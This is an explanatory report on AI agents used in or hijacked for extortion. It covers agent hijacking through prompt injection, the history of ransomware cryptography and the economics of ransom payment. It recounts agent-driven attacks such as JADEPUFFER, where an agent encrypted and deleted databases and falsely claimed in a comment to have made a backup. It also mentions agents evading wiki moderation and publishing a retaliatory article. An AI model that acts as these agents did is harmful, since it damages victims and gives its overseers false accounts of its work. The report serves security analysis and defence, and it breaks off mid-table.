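# Extortion through hijacked AI agents that control money or physical systems

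## What agent hijacking and extortion are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a bookkeeper's agent can find an overdue bill, log in to the bank and pay it. Companies and private users now give agents access to bank and brokerage accounts, to email and sometimes to machines. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can redirect an agent and use its access. There is much less evidence on whether the outsider could also hold that access to ransom.

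Suppose a firm that manages a small office building gives an agent two jobs. Every morning, the agent reads the firm's inbox, compares new invoices with the orders on file and pays the ones that match. During the day, it reads the temperature sensors and opens or closes the heating valves. The agent makes payments using a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account or system. It controls the heating through an actuator, which is a device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve or lock. Nobody at the firm approves individual payments or valve adjustments.

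Financial assistants differ in how freely they can act. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that runs on a language model, holds assets or payment credentials, and plans and makes transactions without a person approving each one. The paper distinguishes four levels of autonomy. A level 0 agent only gives advice. A level 1 agent can make pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. A level 2 agent acts within a policy that people review periodically, and at level 3 people set only the goals and constraints. The invoice agent would be at level 1 if the firm restricted it to a few known suppliers and small sums, and at level 2 if it could act more freely. Someone who misleads a level 2 agent may get a payment, whereas misleading a level 0 agent only results in bad advice to a manager.

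An agent observes the state of things, reasons about its goal, selects an action and feeds the result into its next decision. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that with a standalone model, many failures end at the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on that text. In an agent, a misleading input can alter the reasoning and trigger a tool that changes something in the world, and the agent then treats the result as fact. For example, if the invoice agent pays a fraudulent bill in March, the ledger lists the payee as an existing supplier in April.

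Hijacking means making someone else's agent pursue an outsider's goal with the access its owner gave it. One much-discussed form is indirect prompt injection, where the outsider places instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Hijacking differs from the older crime of stealing a credential and using it directly, because the outsider does not need the firm's bank password if the agent already has it. The two can occur together. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated a January 2026 case in which both were possible. A researcher had found hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, exposed on the public internet. The researcher could use them to access the credentials of connected applications and to direct the agents.

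Extortion is demanding payment to end a harm or to refrain from causing one. An outsider who makes the invoice agent pay a false bill, without demanding anything from the firm, has committed theft or fraud. An outsider who shuts off the heating in January and demands money to restore it has committed extortion, as has one who demands money not to publish correspondence the agent has read.

### Three kinds of incident under similar headlines

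Press coverage of AI and extortion groups together incidents that have little in common except that an AI agent was involved. In the most common kind, criminals use their own AI agent to break in. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described one such system, whose users traded stealth for speed and which left noisy traces. According to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026), Russian hackers stole hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company, tried to extort $500,000, and used AI both to set the demand and to negotiate. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN about a breach in which more than 30 types of AI agents had probed a customer's systems, and the attack had copied data and encrypted the whole file system within 14 minutes. Staff noticed about four and a half hours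 later. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* lists the account as unverified, and the company remains unnamed.

These cases show that criminals can automate much of the work of extortion, including the haggling. Because none of the victims needed to own an agent, the cases do not show whether a victim's own agent would give an extortionist any leverage.

This report is about criminals who hijack an AI agent that the victim installed and trusts. Most of the public evidence so far comes from researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to the memory that agents keep between sessions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were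 developing tools to hijack agents.

An agent can also do harm with no outsider involved. One Australian asked an AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to what Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the country's first known autonomous AI hack. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun drew attention for publishing a hostile article about a person, apparently in retaliation, though it is not certain that the agent acted alone. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), which covered the story, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without having seen its prompt. Threats that models make of their own accord fall outside this subject, because preventing them depends on how developers train and supervise the models rather than on keeping outsiders out.

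Headlines use the word "hijack" for different kinds of incident. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, used it for agents that, on their own initiative, made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months while evading its moderation. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, used it for an attackers' agent that takes over other people's AI models. The second case is closer to the subject of this report because the victims lose control of something they own. But the attackers wanted free use of the models, which they used to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

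### What an extortionist needs

Besides control of an agent, an extortionist needs control of something valuable, the ability to cause harm that the victim cannot quickly undo, a believable promise to stop, and a way to be paid. The office building example shows how easily one of these can be missing.

How much leverage a hijacker gains depends on what the owner let the agent control and on the circumstances. Control of the heating gives a lot of leverage in January but almost none in June. A payment credential capped at $200 a day gives little at any time. Because a hijacker works with the access the owner gave the agent, the owner has already set a rough upper limit on the stakes, usually without thinking about extortion.

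The second requirement is hard to meet. If the caretaker can walk to the boiler room and turn the valve by hand, the firm has no reason to pay anyone. The outsider could threaten to burst the pipes, but would have nothing left to offer once they had burst. Mao and colleagues count the irreversibility of transactions among the things that set finance apart from other uses of agents. A payment that nobody can reverse is a serious loss, but it is a poor basis for a ransom unless the outsider can credibly offer to send the money back. A harm suits an extortionist better if it is continuing or has not happened yet, and if the outsider can stop it while the victim cannot.

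The victim also has to believe the attacker's promise. An attacker who uses ransomware, malicious software that withholds data or systems for payment, can sell the victim the key that unlocks the files. Someone who has hijacked the heating agent can only promise to leave it alone in future. The firm cannot check that promise, and other attackers could still exploit the same weakness. The firm would probably do better to disconnect the agent and spend the money on repairs.

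Payment is the most mundane of the four elements, but attackers still get it wrong. In June 2026, criminals used their own agent to carry out a ransomware attack called JADEPUFFER. The agent neither saved the encryption key nor gave a working payment address, and Trend Micro observed that even a willing victim could not have paid. The attackers had control and did lasting harm, but they could not keep a promise to restore the data and had no way to collect payment.

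### Hijacking and ransom in the same incident

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of outsiders steering a victim's own agent and then demanding a ransom. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because a firm that pays quietly has little reason to disclose it, and an investigator may file the incident under data theft without recording the agent's part. Several documented cases involve either a hijacked agent or a ransom demand, and one criminal group has been involved in both kinds of case.

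That group, TeamPCP, claimed responsibility in late March 2026 for tampering with several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, a program that connects a company's systems to various AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP had used its access to plant software that stole cloud keys and other credentials, then made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. This is the closest documented link between AI software and a ransom, but the attackers used the AI component as a way in and did not need to steer an agent to take the credentials.

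By September, TeamPCP had come closer to extortion through hijacked agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reported Google's finding that the group's malware had in some cases pushed AI coding assistants into running scripts that the attackers controlled, which is hijacking in the strict sense. But Mitchell does not link a particular hijacked assistant to a particular demand, and writes that the data the group stole "could later be sold or used in extortion".

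Google's September findings also included two extortion attempts in which the stolen data included AI material. Attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release them unless it paid. Others took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI, and used them for extortion. The AI material was useful for extortion because it was confidential, like any other private file, so the threat would work the same way if the victim had never run an agent.

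The theft of an agent's credentials has affected many more organisations. In August 2025 attackers stole from Salesloft the access tokens of its AI chat agent, Drift, which companies connect to their customer databases. They used the tokens to reach those databases over at least ten days, and Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The people behind a Telegram channel then claimed responsibility for the hack and promoted a forum that would publish the data of victims who refused to negotiate a ransom. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that they had shared no details to prove the claim, so the link between the theft and the threat is doubtful. Once the thieves had the tokens, they again did not need to steer the agent.

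In April 2026, attackers got into internal systems at Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, using a token they had obtained through an outside AI tool, Context.ai. The stolen data was offered to buyers in criminal forums, at a price that RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility* put at $2 million. Borecraft (2026), a minor website and the weaker of the two sources, adds that Vercel told TechCrunch it had received no ransom message, and that the real ShinyHunters group denied involvement. If that is right, the case was not extortion, because the attackers demanded nothing from Vercel.

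In reported cases where outsiders hijacked agents that hold money, the attackers took the money without making any demands. Rescana, summarising work by the security company Zscaler and others, described campaigns that planted instructions for agents and led to cryptocurrency payments into the attackers' wallets.

Beyond these cases, there are only demonstrations and forecasts. The July attacks and the exposed OpenClaw panels demonstrated that someone could have taken control, but no victim faced a demand. Wang and Saxena (2026) warn in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that an attacker who controls a small share of the trading agents now in use could set off a market crash. Their evidence comes from a simulated market, so it bears on how such agents trade, not on what criminals will try.

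Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 in which researchers had carried out attacks and published their materials. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on the prompts, memory and tools of a single agent, while attacks that persist or unfold over a long period had received less attention. This gap matters for extortion because an extortionist has to keep control for as long as the victim takes to decide, which may be days. Baek and colleagues caution that their findings describe only the studies they selected and that such research may exist elsewhere.

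### How many agents hold money or machines

The clearest count of agents with access to money comes from one company, Robinhood, a US brokerage for private investors. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts, which customers have opened to agents, by September 2026. The figure does not include how much money the accounts hold or how much an agent may do before a person has to approve.

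Figures for payments between agents are less reliable. The people who proposed ERC-8183, a draft standard for commerce between agents on the Ethereum blockchain, cited more than $3 million in transactions on one platform with no escrow or verification. Mao and colleagues repeat the figure but warn that it is unaudited. They also found that in early 2026 the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, was live, while several other payment systems were drafts or proposals with little use.

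Official counts of agent accounts will miss assistants that log in with their owner's password, because they look much like the owner to the bank. Enough customers seem to give assistants their passwords that Bank of America has asked them to stop, as Cluley (2026) reported in November in *Smashing Security podcast #491*.

There seems to be no comparable public count for agents that operate machines in buildings, vehicles or factories. This leaves the heating half of the office example without a real number to compare it with, unlike the invoice half.

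## How ransomware developed, from 1989 to AI-run attacks

Criminals took about thirty years to make ransomware a dependable business. The first extortionists could damage a victim's files but not lock them securely, and those who later solved that problem had no safe way to collect the money. AI agents became involved only in 2025. So far they have taken over some of the work people did in extortion schemes, but victims still pay for the same things as before.

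### A lock that only the attacker can open

The first documented ransomware was posted to subscribers of a mailing list in 1989, on a floppy disk that promised information about AIDS. The disk carried a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. The 90th time the computer started up, the program hid the folders and scrambled the names of the files on the main drive. It then displayed a message telling the user to renew a software licence by sending $189 to the "PC Cyborg Corporation" at a post office box in Panama.

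Jim Bates, who took the program apart for the journal *Virus Bulletin*, found that it had scrambled the names of the files but not their contents. It used fixed tables to scramble the names, so anyone who had the tables could reverse the damage, and a program called CLEARAID soon did so automatically. The British anti-virus industry traced the disks to Joseph Popp, an evolutionary biologist, who said the money was meant for AIDS research. He never stood trial, because the authorities declared him mentally unfit.

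Popp's program used symmetric encryption, in which the same secret key both scrambles and restores the data. If a program carries that key to the victim's computer, a specialist who takes apart one copy of the program can extract the key and give it to every victim.

In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung, working at Columbia University, showed how an extortionist could avoid this. Their method, described in *Cryptovirology: Extortion-Based Security Threats and Countermeasures*, used public-key encryption, in which a private key unlocks what a public key has locked. The attacker makes both keys, puts the public key into the malicious program and keeps the private key.

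Someone can hold the key that locked a file and still be unable to open it, because some calculations are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from a product 600 digits long. RSA, a standard public-key method, relies on this difficulty.

A toy version of RSA uses the primes 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, together with the number 3. To lock the message 4, the computer calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The private key is 7, and unlocking the message means dividing 31⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. To find the private key, the attacker used the two primes to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then chose 7 because multiplying it by the public key's 3 gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided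 by 20. Anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11 and repeat the calculation. With a 600-digit product, the victim can read the public key in the malware but cannot find the primes needed to calculate the private key.

Public-key encryption is too slow for large numbers of files, so Young and Yung combined it with faster symmetric encryption. On the victim's computer, the program generates a random symmetric key and encrypts the files with it. It then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key and erases the unencrypted copy. The victim sends the encrypted key to the attacker with the payment. The attacker decrypts it with the private key and sends back the symmetric key, which unlocks only that victim's files. The private key never leaves the attacker, so other victims can't use it to recover their files.

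An extortionist could now sell victims a decryption key that they needed, could not get elsewhere, and that cost almost nothing to hand over. The method still fails against a victim with good backups. It also requires the attacker to store and erase the right keys, which several later attackers failed to do.

### Collecting money and reaching more victims

Young and Yung built only an experimental version, on a Macintosh. They expected that extortionists would one day demand electronic money, which hardly existed at the time. Criminals began to use RSA in ransomware around 2006, but payment remained awkward. One Russian operation, WinLock, used no encryption. It blocked the screen with pornographic images and sold the unlocking code by premium-rate text message for about $10. The group reportedly earned more than $16 million before Russian police arrested nine people in August 2010. Easy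 payment seems to have mattered more than encryption, at least for small sums.

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined public-key encryption with payment in bitcoin, a digital currency people can send to each other without a bank. Victims could also pay with prepaid cash vouchers. The program demanded about $300 within 72 or 100 hours and threatened to destroy the private key after that. In November the operators added a service for people who had missed the deadline, priced at 10 bitcoin. They had also cut the ordinary price from 2 bitcoin to 0.3 as the currency's value changed.

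Estimates of what CryptoLocker earned differ widely. The news site ZDNet traced about $27 million in bitcoin that moved over two months through four addresses victims had posted. A later calculation put the total at about $3 million, with about 1.3 per cent of victims paying. The lower figure fits the other numbers better. The US Department of Justice counted more than 234,000 infected computers. If 1.3 per cent of those led to a payment, there were about 3,000 payments, which at $300 each would total less than $1 million, although late payers owed much more.

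In mid-2014, police forces and security companies took down the network of infected computers that distributed CryptoLocker, and one of the companies obtained the operators' database of private keys. Two firms then gave victims their keys for free, although nobody had broken the encryption. CryptoDefense, one of CryptoLocker's imitators, mistakenly left the private key on the victim's own computer.

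Before WannaCry appeared in May 2017, most ransomware depended on someone opening an attachment. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including those of British hospitals. It was much less effective at collecting money. Its victims paid into the same three bitcoin addresses, so the attackers had no reliable way to tell who had paid and whose files to unlock.

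More careful criminals divided the work instead. In ransomware as a service, developers write the malicious software and rent it to affiliates, who break into victims' networks and use it there. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an August 2026 report from a security company that watches criminal forums, dates the arrangement to 2016 and finds that it accounted for most of the market by 2019. Affiliates did not need to know how to write encryption software, but they still had to get into a network, find what was valuable and take control of it. According to ZeroFox, a typical affiliate is competent at one or two stages of an attack and relies on written playbooks or colleagues for the rest. The company considers this shortage of skill the main limit on the number of ransomware attacks, which is why it takes the threat from AI agents seriously.

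### Stolen data as a second threat

Backups remained the best defence against these attacks, because a company that could restore its own files had little reason to buy a key. At West Point in 2003, Young had described a way round backups in which the attacker steals the information and threatens to publish it, so that the victim keeps the data but loses control over who else sees it.

Sixteen years passed before criminals made this routine. ZeroFox credits a group called Maze with pioneering double extortion in late 2019. In double extortion, attackers encrypt a victim's data and also threaten to publish a stolen copy. By the end of 2020, attackers had used the tactic with at least 15 ransomware families, in roughly 1,200 incidents. It spread much faster than ransomware as a service had, probably because a gang already inside a network only had to copy files and set up a website to publish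 them.

Ransomware attacks also became more damaging. In 2022 the Conti ransomware hit government, healthcare and industry in Costa Rica, and President Rodrigo Chaves declared a state of emergency. By one estimate, victims worldwide paid a record $1.25 billion in 2023, before the total fell to $813 million in 2024.

Some extortionists then stopped using encryption. If threatening to publish stolen data is enough, they don't need encryption software or a system for issuing keys, and the victim's business can keep running during negotiations. The people who claimed responsibility for the 2025 Salesloft thefts made this kind of threat. But a promise to delete stolen data is worth less to a victim than a decryption key, because the victim can test a key on a file, while nobody can prove that every copy of the data is gone.

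### Extortionists who use AI agents

In 2025, extortionists began giving parts of this work to AI agents. In the cases below, the attackers used their own agents rather than hijacking a victim's.

In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed the first prominent case, in which an attacker used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. ZeroFox reports that the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 and that a person directed the campaign throughout. The form of extortion was familiar. The number of victims is more significant than the size of the demands if, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, one operator was doing work that would normally have needed several people.

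Aurora, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, used an agent in a similar way in spring 2026. Gambit Security obtained six weeks of the group's session logs. According to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*, they show an operator directing Cursor, a coding agent owned by SpaceX, inside ten target organisations. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) gives a lower count of confirmed breaches, naming a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms.

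It is less clear how much the agent contributed. Reuters describes it as helping the group to break in, whereas IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports that the attackers used it after they already had access, in 28 documented sessions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and did not always succeed. Such logs are valuable because they record the instructions as well as the results. Investigators usually have only the traces on the victim's side, and have to guess who or what gave the orders.

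### JADEPUFFER and the meaning of "end to end"

The strongest claim of autonomy concerns JADEPUFFER, the June 2026 attack whose agent lost its encryption key. The cloud security company Sysdig published its findings on 1 July. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, assessed the attack as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model drove "end-to-end".

The agent first entered a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building applications on language models, and searched it for passwords and keys. The real target was a separate server that held a company's working databases and a configuration service, which stores the settings that the company's other programs need to run. The agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in the database. It then deleted whole databases.

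Clark thought a model was making the decisions for several reasons. The attack used more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short period, many with comments in plain English explaining why one database was a better target than another. People rarely comment code they will use only once, but language models do so by default. The agent also acted on free text planted on the target machine in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

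The timing is better evidence that an AI agent ran the attack than the comments in the code, which a person copying from a chatbot would also leave. At 19:34:36 the agent tried to log in to an administrator account it had just created, and failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it issued 15 lines of new code that removed the faulty account and created a working one, and 11 seconds after that it logged in. A person would have had to read the error, find the cause, write the correction and send it in the same half-minute. Clark found the same pattern elsewhere in the attack, with each correction fitting the particular fault.

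The attack failed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and neither stored it nor sent it anywhere, so the victim could have paid and still not recovered the records. Young and Yung's arrangement, by then thirty years old, prevents this by leaving an encrypted copy of the key with the victim for the attacker to decrypt.

The payment address was also odd because it appears as an example throughout bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Trend Micro concluded that a willing victim could not have paid, but Clark is less certain. The address belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and every deposit was moved out immediately. Without seeing the agent's instructions, Clark could not tell whether the attackers controlled the wallet or a stranger collects money that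 people send there by mistake.

The agent's account of its own work is also unreliable. It wrote in a comment that it had already backed up the data it was about to delete, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. A victim who believed the comment might have paid for data that no longer existed.

Within days Clark qualified the description of the attack, saying in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and pointed the operation at its target. The agent had also logged in to the database server with top-level credentials that it had not found in the victim's systems, which suggests that someone had obtained them in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* contrasted these details with news reports of "no human at the keyboard".

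Both descriptions can be true. Nobody seems to have been typing while the attack ran. But "end to end" covers only the stretch from the first break-in to the ransom note, and getting the password to the main target is a large part of any intrusion. It is fairer to say that a person planned the crime and supplied some of the means, and the agent carried it out. Even so, the agent acted more independently than those in earlier cases. According to ZeroFox, the most independent attack publicly reported before it was a Chinese state-linked spying campaign in 2025, in which Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work against about 30 targets.

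Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reported the view of Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, that a human still directs the model and that this operator looked distinctly unskilled. That is a reason to worry less about this attacker, but it is less reassuring about the technology, because an unskilled person still managed to destroy a company's databases.

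### The same attackers, three weeks later

Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July that the operator, JADEPUFFER, had returned that month to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE. The ransom note gave the same email address as the first one, which is the best evidence that the same operator was behind both attacks. This time the program locked its encryption key with a public key, as Young and Yung had proposed, so that whoever held the private key could restore the files. In the note, the operator promised a decryption key within 48 hours of contact and threatened to delete it after seven days. The operator also told victims that each had a unique key, so they could not expect to share one.

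ENCFORGE searches for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, the datasets used to train them and the indexes that AI applications use to look up information. Clark estimates that rebuilding a single company model costs between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and engineering time. A model is a file, and an organisation can keep a copy elsewhere, so Clark's claim that it cannot simply restore a trained model is too strong. His better argument is that a backup restores only an old state of the model. The company may have to repeat weeks or months of later training, and if the training data was on the same machine, it has to reconstruct that data first.

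When its first attempt to deliver the program failed, the agent again persisted, writing and revising six scripts until it had a working method after five minutes and 24 seconds. But the program could not copy data out, and the attackers had no website for publishing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* therefore places the group outside the double-extortion model that most ransomware services use. CryptoLocker did not use double extortion either.

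It is unclear how much real damage the second attack did. Clark's reports mention planted text and captured files, which suggests the Langflow server was at least partly a decoy that Sysdig was watching. If so, the encryption may have hurt nobody. After the first attack, Sysdig said it had not seen operations against other victims.

### The 3AM attack on UK schools

On 3 November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described an attack that appears to have been run partly by a person and partly by a language model. An affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into a UK school estate, then reached other schools by setting up links that let accounts from one school's network log on in another's. Baciu writes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that some parts of the attack showed a person at the keyboard, while others looked like a program that feeds each result to a language model and runs the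 commands it returns.

Most of the evidence comes from the timing of the attacker's commands. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed, then ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one detail after another 49 seconds, and abandoned that approach for a different tool 47 seconds after that. Across nine retries, the gap was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much had changed, whereas moving on to a new task took minutes. Earlier that day, simpler commands had come two to sixteen minutes apart, about what one would expect if a person were reading the output and deciding what to do next. Baciu interprets this pattern as a person choosing the tasks and a model handling the retries.

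Other evidence suggests the same thing. One request to the schools' backup software did not match the manufacturer's documentation, which Baciu regards as a typical mistake of a model writing from memory. The attacker's scripts also had numbered revisions and labelled their own output.

Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so Baciu cannot say which model was involved or whether it ran locally or remotely. A person may even have been copying text between a chatbot and the schools' network. Nine retries are also a small sample, and a skilled attacker with prepared alternatives could switch between them just as quickly. The pattern fits a model better than a person working alone, but it is weaker evidence than Aurora's logs, which show the agent's sessions directly.

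The attacker that hit the schools kept trying after error messages, but none of its tools were new. Apart from the encryption program and a few public tools, it relied on software that comes with Windows. In an earlier Bitdefender study of about 700,000 security incidents, 84 per cent of the severe ones had involved such built-in tools.

### Cheaper attempts, unreliable extortion

Clark argues that the skill needed to run a ransomware operation has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent", which he says in the first report is close to zero if the attacker uses stolen access to a commercial model. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* quotes Roey Eliyahu, head of Salt Security, who expects defenders to have seconds rather than hours between the first warning and serious damage.

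The evidence supports part of this. Retries that used to take up a skilled person's time now take a minute or less, and the second JADEPUFFER attack shows that repeated retries can get an operation past an obstacle. But the agent's running costs are only part of the expense of an attack. The JADEPUFFER operator also had to find a victim, a password and servers, and an extortionist who wants to be paid has to negotiate and deliver a working key. In the 3AM case, the slow part was apparently the person choosing the next task, so faster retries would not have cut the whole attack to seconds.

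Criminals also could not yet buy such an agent ready-made, at least in early August 2026. ZeroFox found none for sale that could carry out a ransomware attack, and concluded that the people able to build one were keeping it to themselves. It did find a busy trade in chatbots adapted for crime, which cost from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime use, and in stolen access to the major commercial models.

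Reliability is the larger problem for the extortionist. The first JADEPUFFER key was unrecoverable, and ZeroFox describes two other failures. In 2026, ransomware called Sicarii contained an encryption fault, reportedly introduced by AI, that made recovery impossible even with the attackers' own decryption program. FunkSec, a group that used AI to help write its software and claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, handled its keys so carelessly that the security company Avast could publish a free decryption program. Human programmers have made both kinds of error too, but an inexperienced operator who relies on a model may not notice a fault in the encryption until a victim complains.

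Established groups have more to lose from such faults. Qilin, Akira and LockBit make their money from negotiated ransoms, which victims pay because they believe they will get their files back. A few widely reported cases in which victims paid but did not get their files back would hurt business for every ransomware group. ZeroFox therefore expects the large groups to use AI for separate stages of an attack and keep people in charge of negotiations. The 3AM attack in September looks much like that. The public cases probably give a poor picture of what is possible, because researchers mostly catch careless attackers.

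JADEPUFFER had a faulty key, but the operator corrected the design within three weeks. ZeroFox thinks broad adoption could take 12 to 18 months from the first attack, and compares it with the spread of double extortion. Adoption may take longer than that comparison suggests, because building a dependable agent is harder than copying files and opening a website. But attackers do not have to improve the models themselves.

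Small organisations may be affected first. A gang that needs several skilled people for weeks has to choose victims who can pay for that work, but FunkSec's demands averaged only about $10,000. If an agent carries out the attacks, an extortionist demanding that little can afford many failed attempts and can target firms that were previously not worth the effort.

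## Why victims pay, and when extortion gives way to theft

An extortionist earns nothing unless the victim decides to pay, no matter how little the attack costs. Economists have modelled that decision since 2017, and companies that negotiate with ransomware gangs publish figures on how often victims pay. These models and figures are useful for judging extortion through hijacked agents, because a firm that has lost control of its agent would weigh a demand much as a ransomware victim does.

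### The victim's calculation

The first formal model, in *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), is a game with two stages. In the first, organisations decide how much effort to put into backups, while an attacker decides how hard to attack and how much to demand. In the second, the victims either pay or lose their data for good.

Frequent backups leave a victim with less to lose, so the model divides L, the cost of losing the data, by b, the backup effort. Paying is worthwhile if the ransom is no more than L/b. For example, a firm that would pay at most $100,000 with monthly backups would pay at most $25,000 if it backed up four times a month.

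In this model, the interruption to business costs the same whether or not the victim pays, so it doesn't affect the decision. This assumption fits a firm worried mainly about its records better than it fits a hospital or factory, which may pay mainly to get back to work sooner.

The model also assumes that paying always restores the data. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) relaxes that assumption. It adapts older models of hostage-taking, and the important quantity is what the victim would lose without the files. That loss is close to zero for a victim with a recent backup. If the files might stay lost even after payment, the amount worth paying falls in proportion to that chance. Some victims have received a genuine key and still not recovered every file.

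In the simplest form, paying makes financial sense only if

p × V > ransom

where V is the loss that only the attacker's cooperation can avert, and p is the chance that the attacker delivers.

Suppose an outage costs a company $200,000 a day. Its staff need 10 days to restore service without the attacker's key, or 4 days with it. A working key would save 6 days, so V is $1.2 million. If the company thinks the key has a 70 per cent chance of working, it would be worth paying up to 0.7 × $1.2 million, or $840,000. The company loses $800,000 over the first 4 days whether or not it pays, so that loss doesn't affect the calculation.

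Now suppose the company could restore service on its own in 5 days. The key would save only one day, so V falls to $200,000 and the most worth paying is $140,000. Halving the recovery time cuts V by five-sixths. If the company could recover in 4 days, it would have no financial reason to pay, although the outage would still cost it $800,000.

The value of p can be zero, as it was in the first JADEPUFFER attack, where the agent lost the key. It can also change during negotiations. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a January 2020 case in which the attackers stopped answering for several weeks, then said a virus had made their whole team ill. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims, thought this was a poor excuse at the time, but now thinks they may well have had Covid-19. The company in the example would have recovered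 without the attackers' help long before they wrote back.

Real victims have to guess both numbers, often within days and with their systems down. The formula also treats a 70 per cent chance of saving $1.2 million as worth exactly $840,000, but a firm close to bankruptcy might pay more, and another might refuse on principle. The formula has no good way to count danger to patients or staff.

### Backups as a shared defence

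Widespread backups can deter attacks as well as reduce each victim's loss. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) simulated 100 identical organisations and varied the cost of backing up. When backups were very cheap, every organisation kept good ones and would pay only a small ransom. The attacker stayed away because the income would not cover the expenses. When backups cost somewhat more, each organisation cut back on them and the attacks resumed, although all of them would have been better off maintaining their backups. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), which presents a later model, credits the 2017 paper with discovering this shared deterrent effect.

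The gap arises because a firm pays the full cost of its own backups, while the benefit of discouraging attackers is shared by everyone. Laszka and colleagues found the same gap however much weight the simulated organisations gave to future losses, so procrastination does not explain it.

The simulation also varied the cost of attacking. When attacks were cheap, deterrence was no longer realistic, though coordinated backups still reduced the harm. This result matters more now that AI agents can retry failed steps in under a minute. But the simulation measures cost in arbitrary units, so it cannot show whether real attacks have become cheap enough to make deterrence unrealistic.

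Backups have no such deterrent effect on people who only steal data.

### How many victims pay

Nobody has a complete record of ransom payments. Coveware, owned by the backup company Veeam, publishes quarterly figures from its own cases, most recently in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). GuidePoint, a security company that also negotiates for victims, does the same, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026).

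Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments to addresses that it has linked to criminals. Its figures for 2025 appeared in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The security company Sophos (2026) commissioned a survey of victims. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, adds up the payments that financial institutions report. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) summarises FinCEN's totals.

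| Who gathers the figures | Period | Share who paid | Size of payment | What the figures miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | July–September 2026 | Just over 20% | Median $400,000, average $1,025,278 | Victims who hire another negotiator or none |
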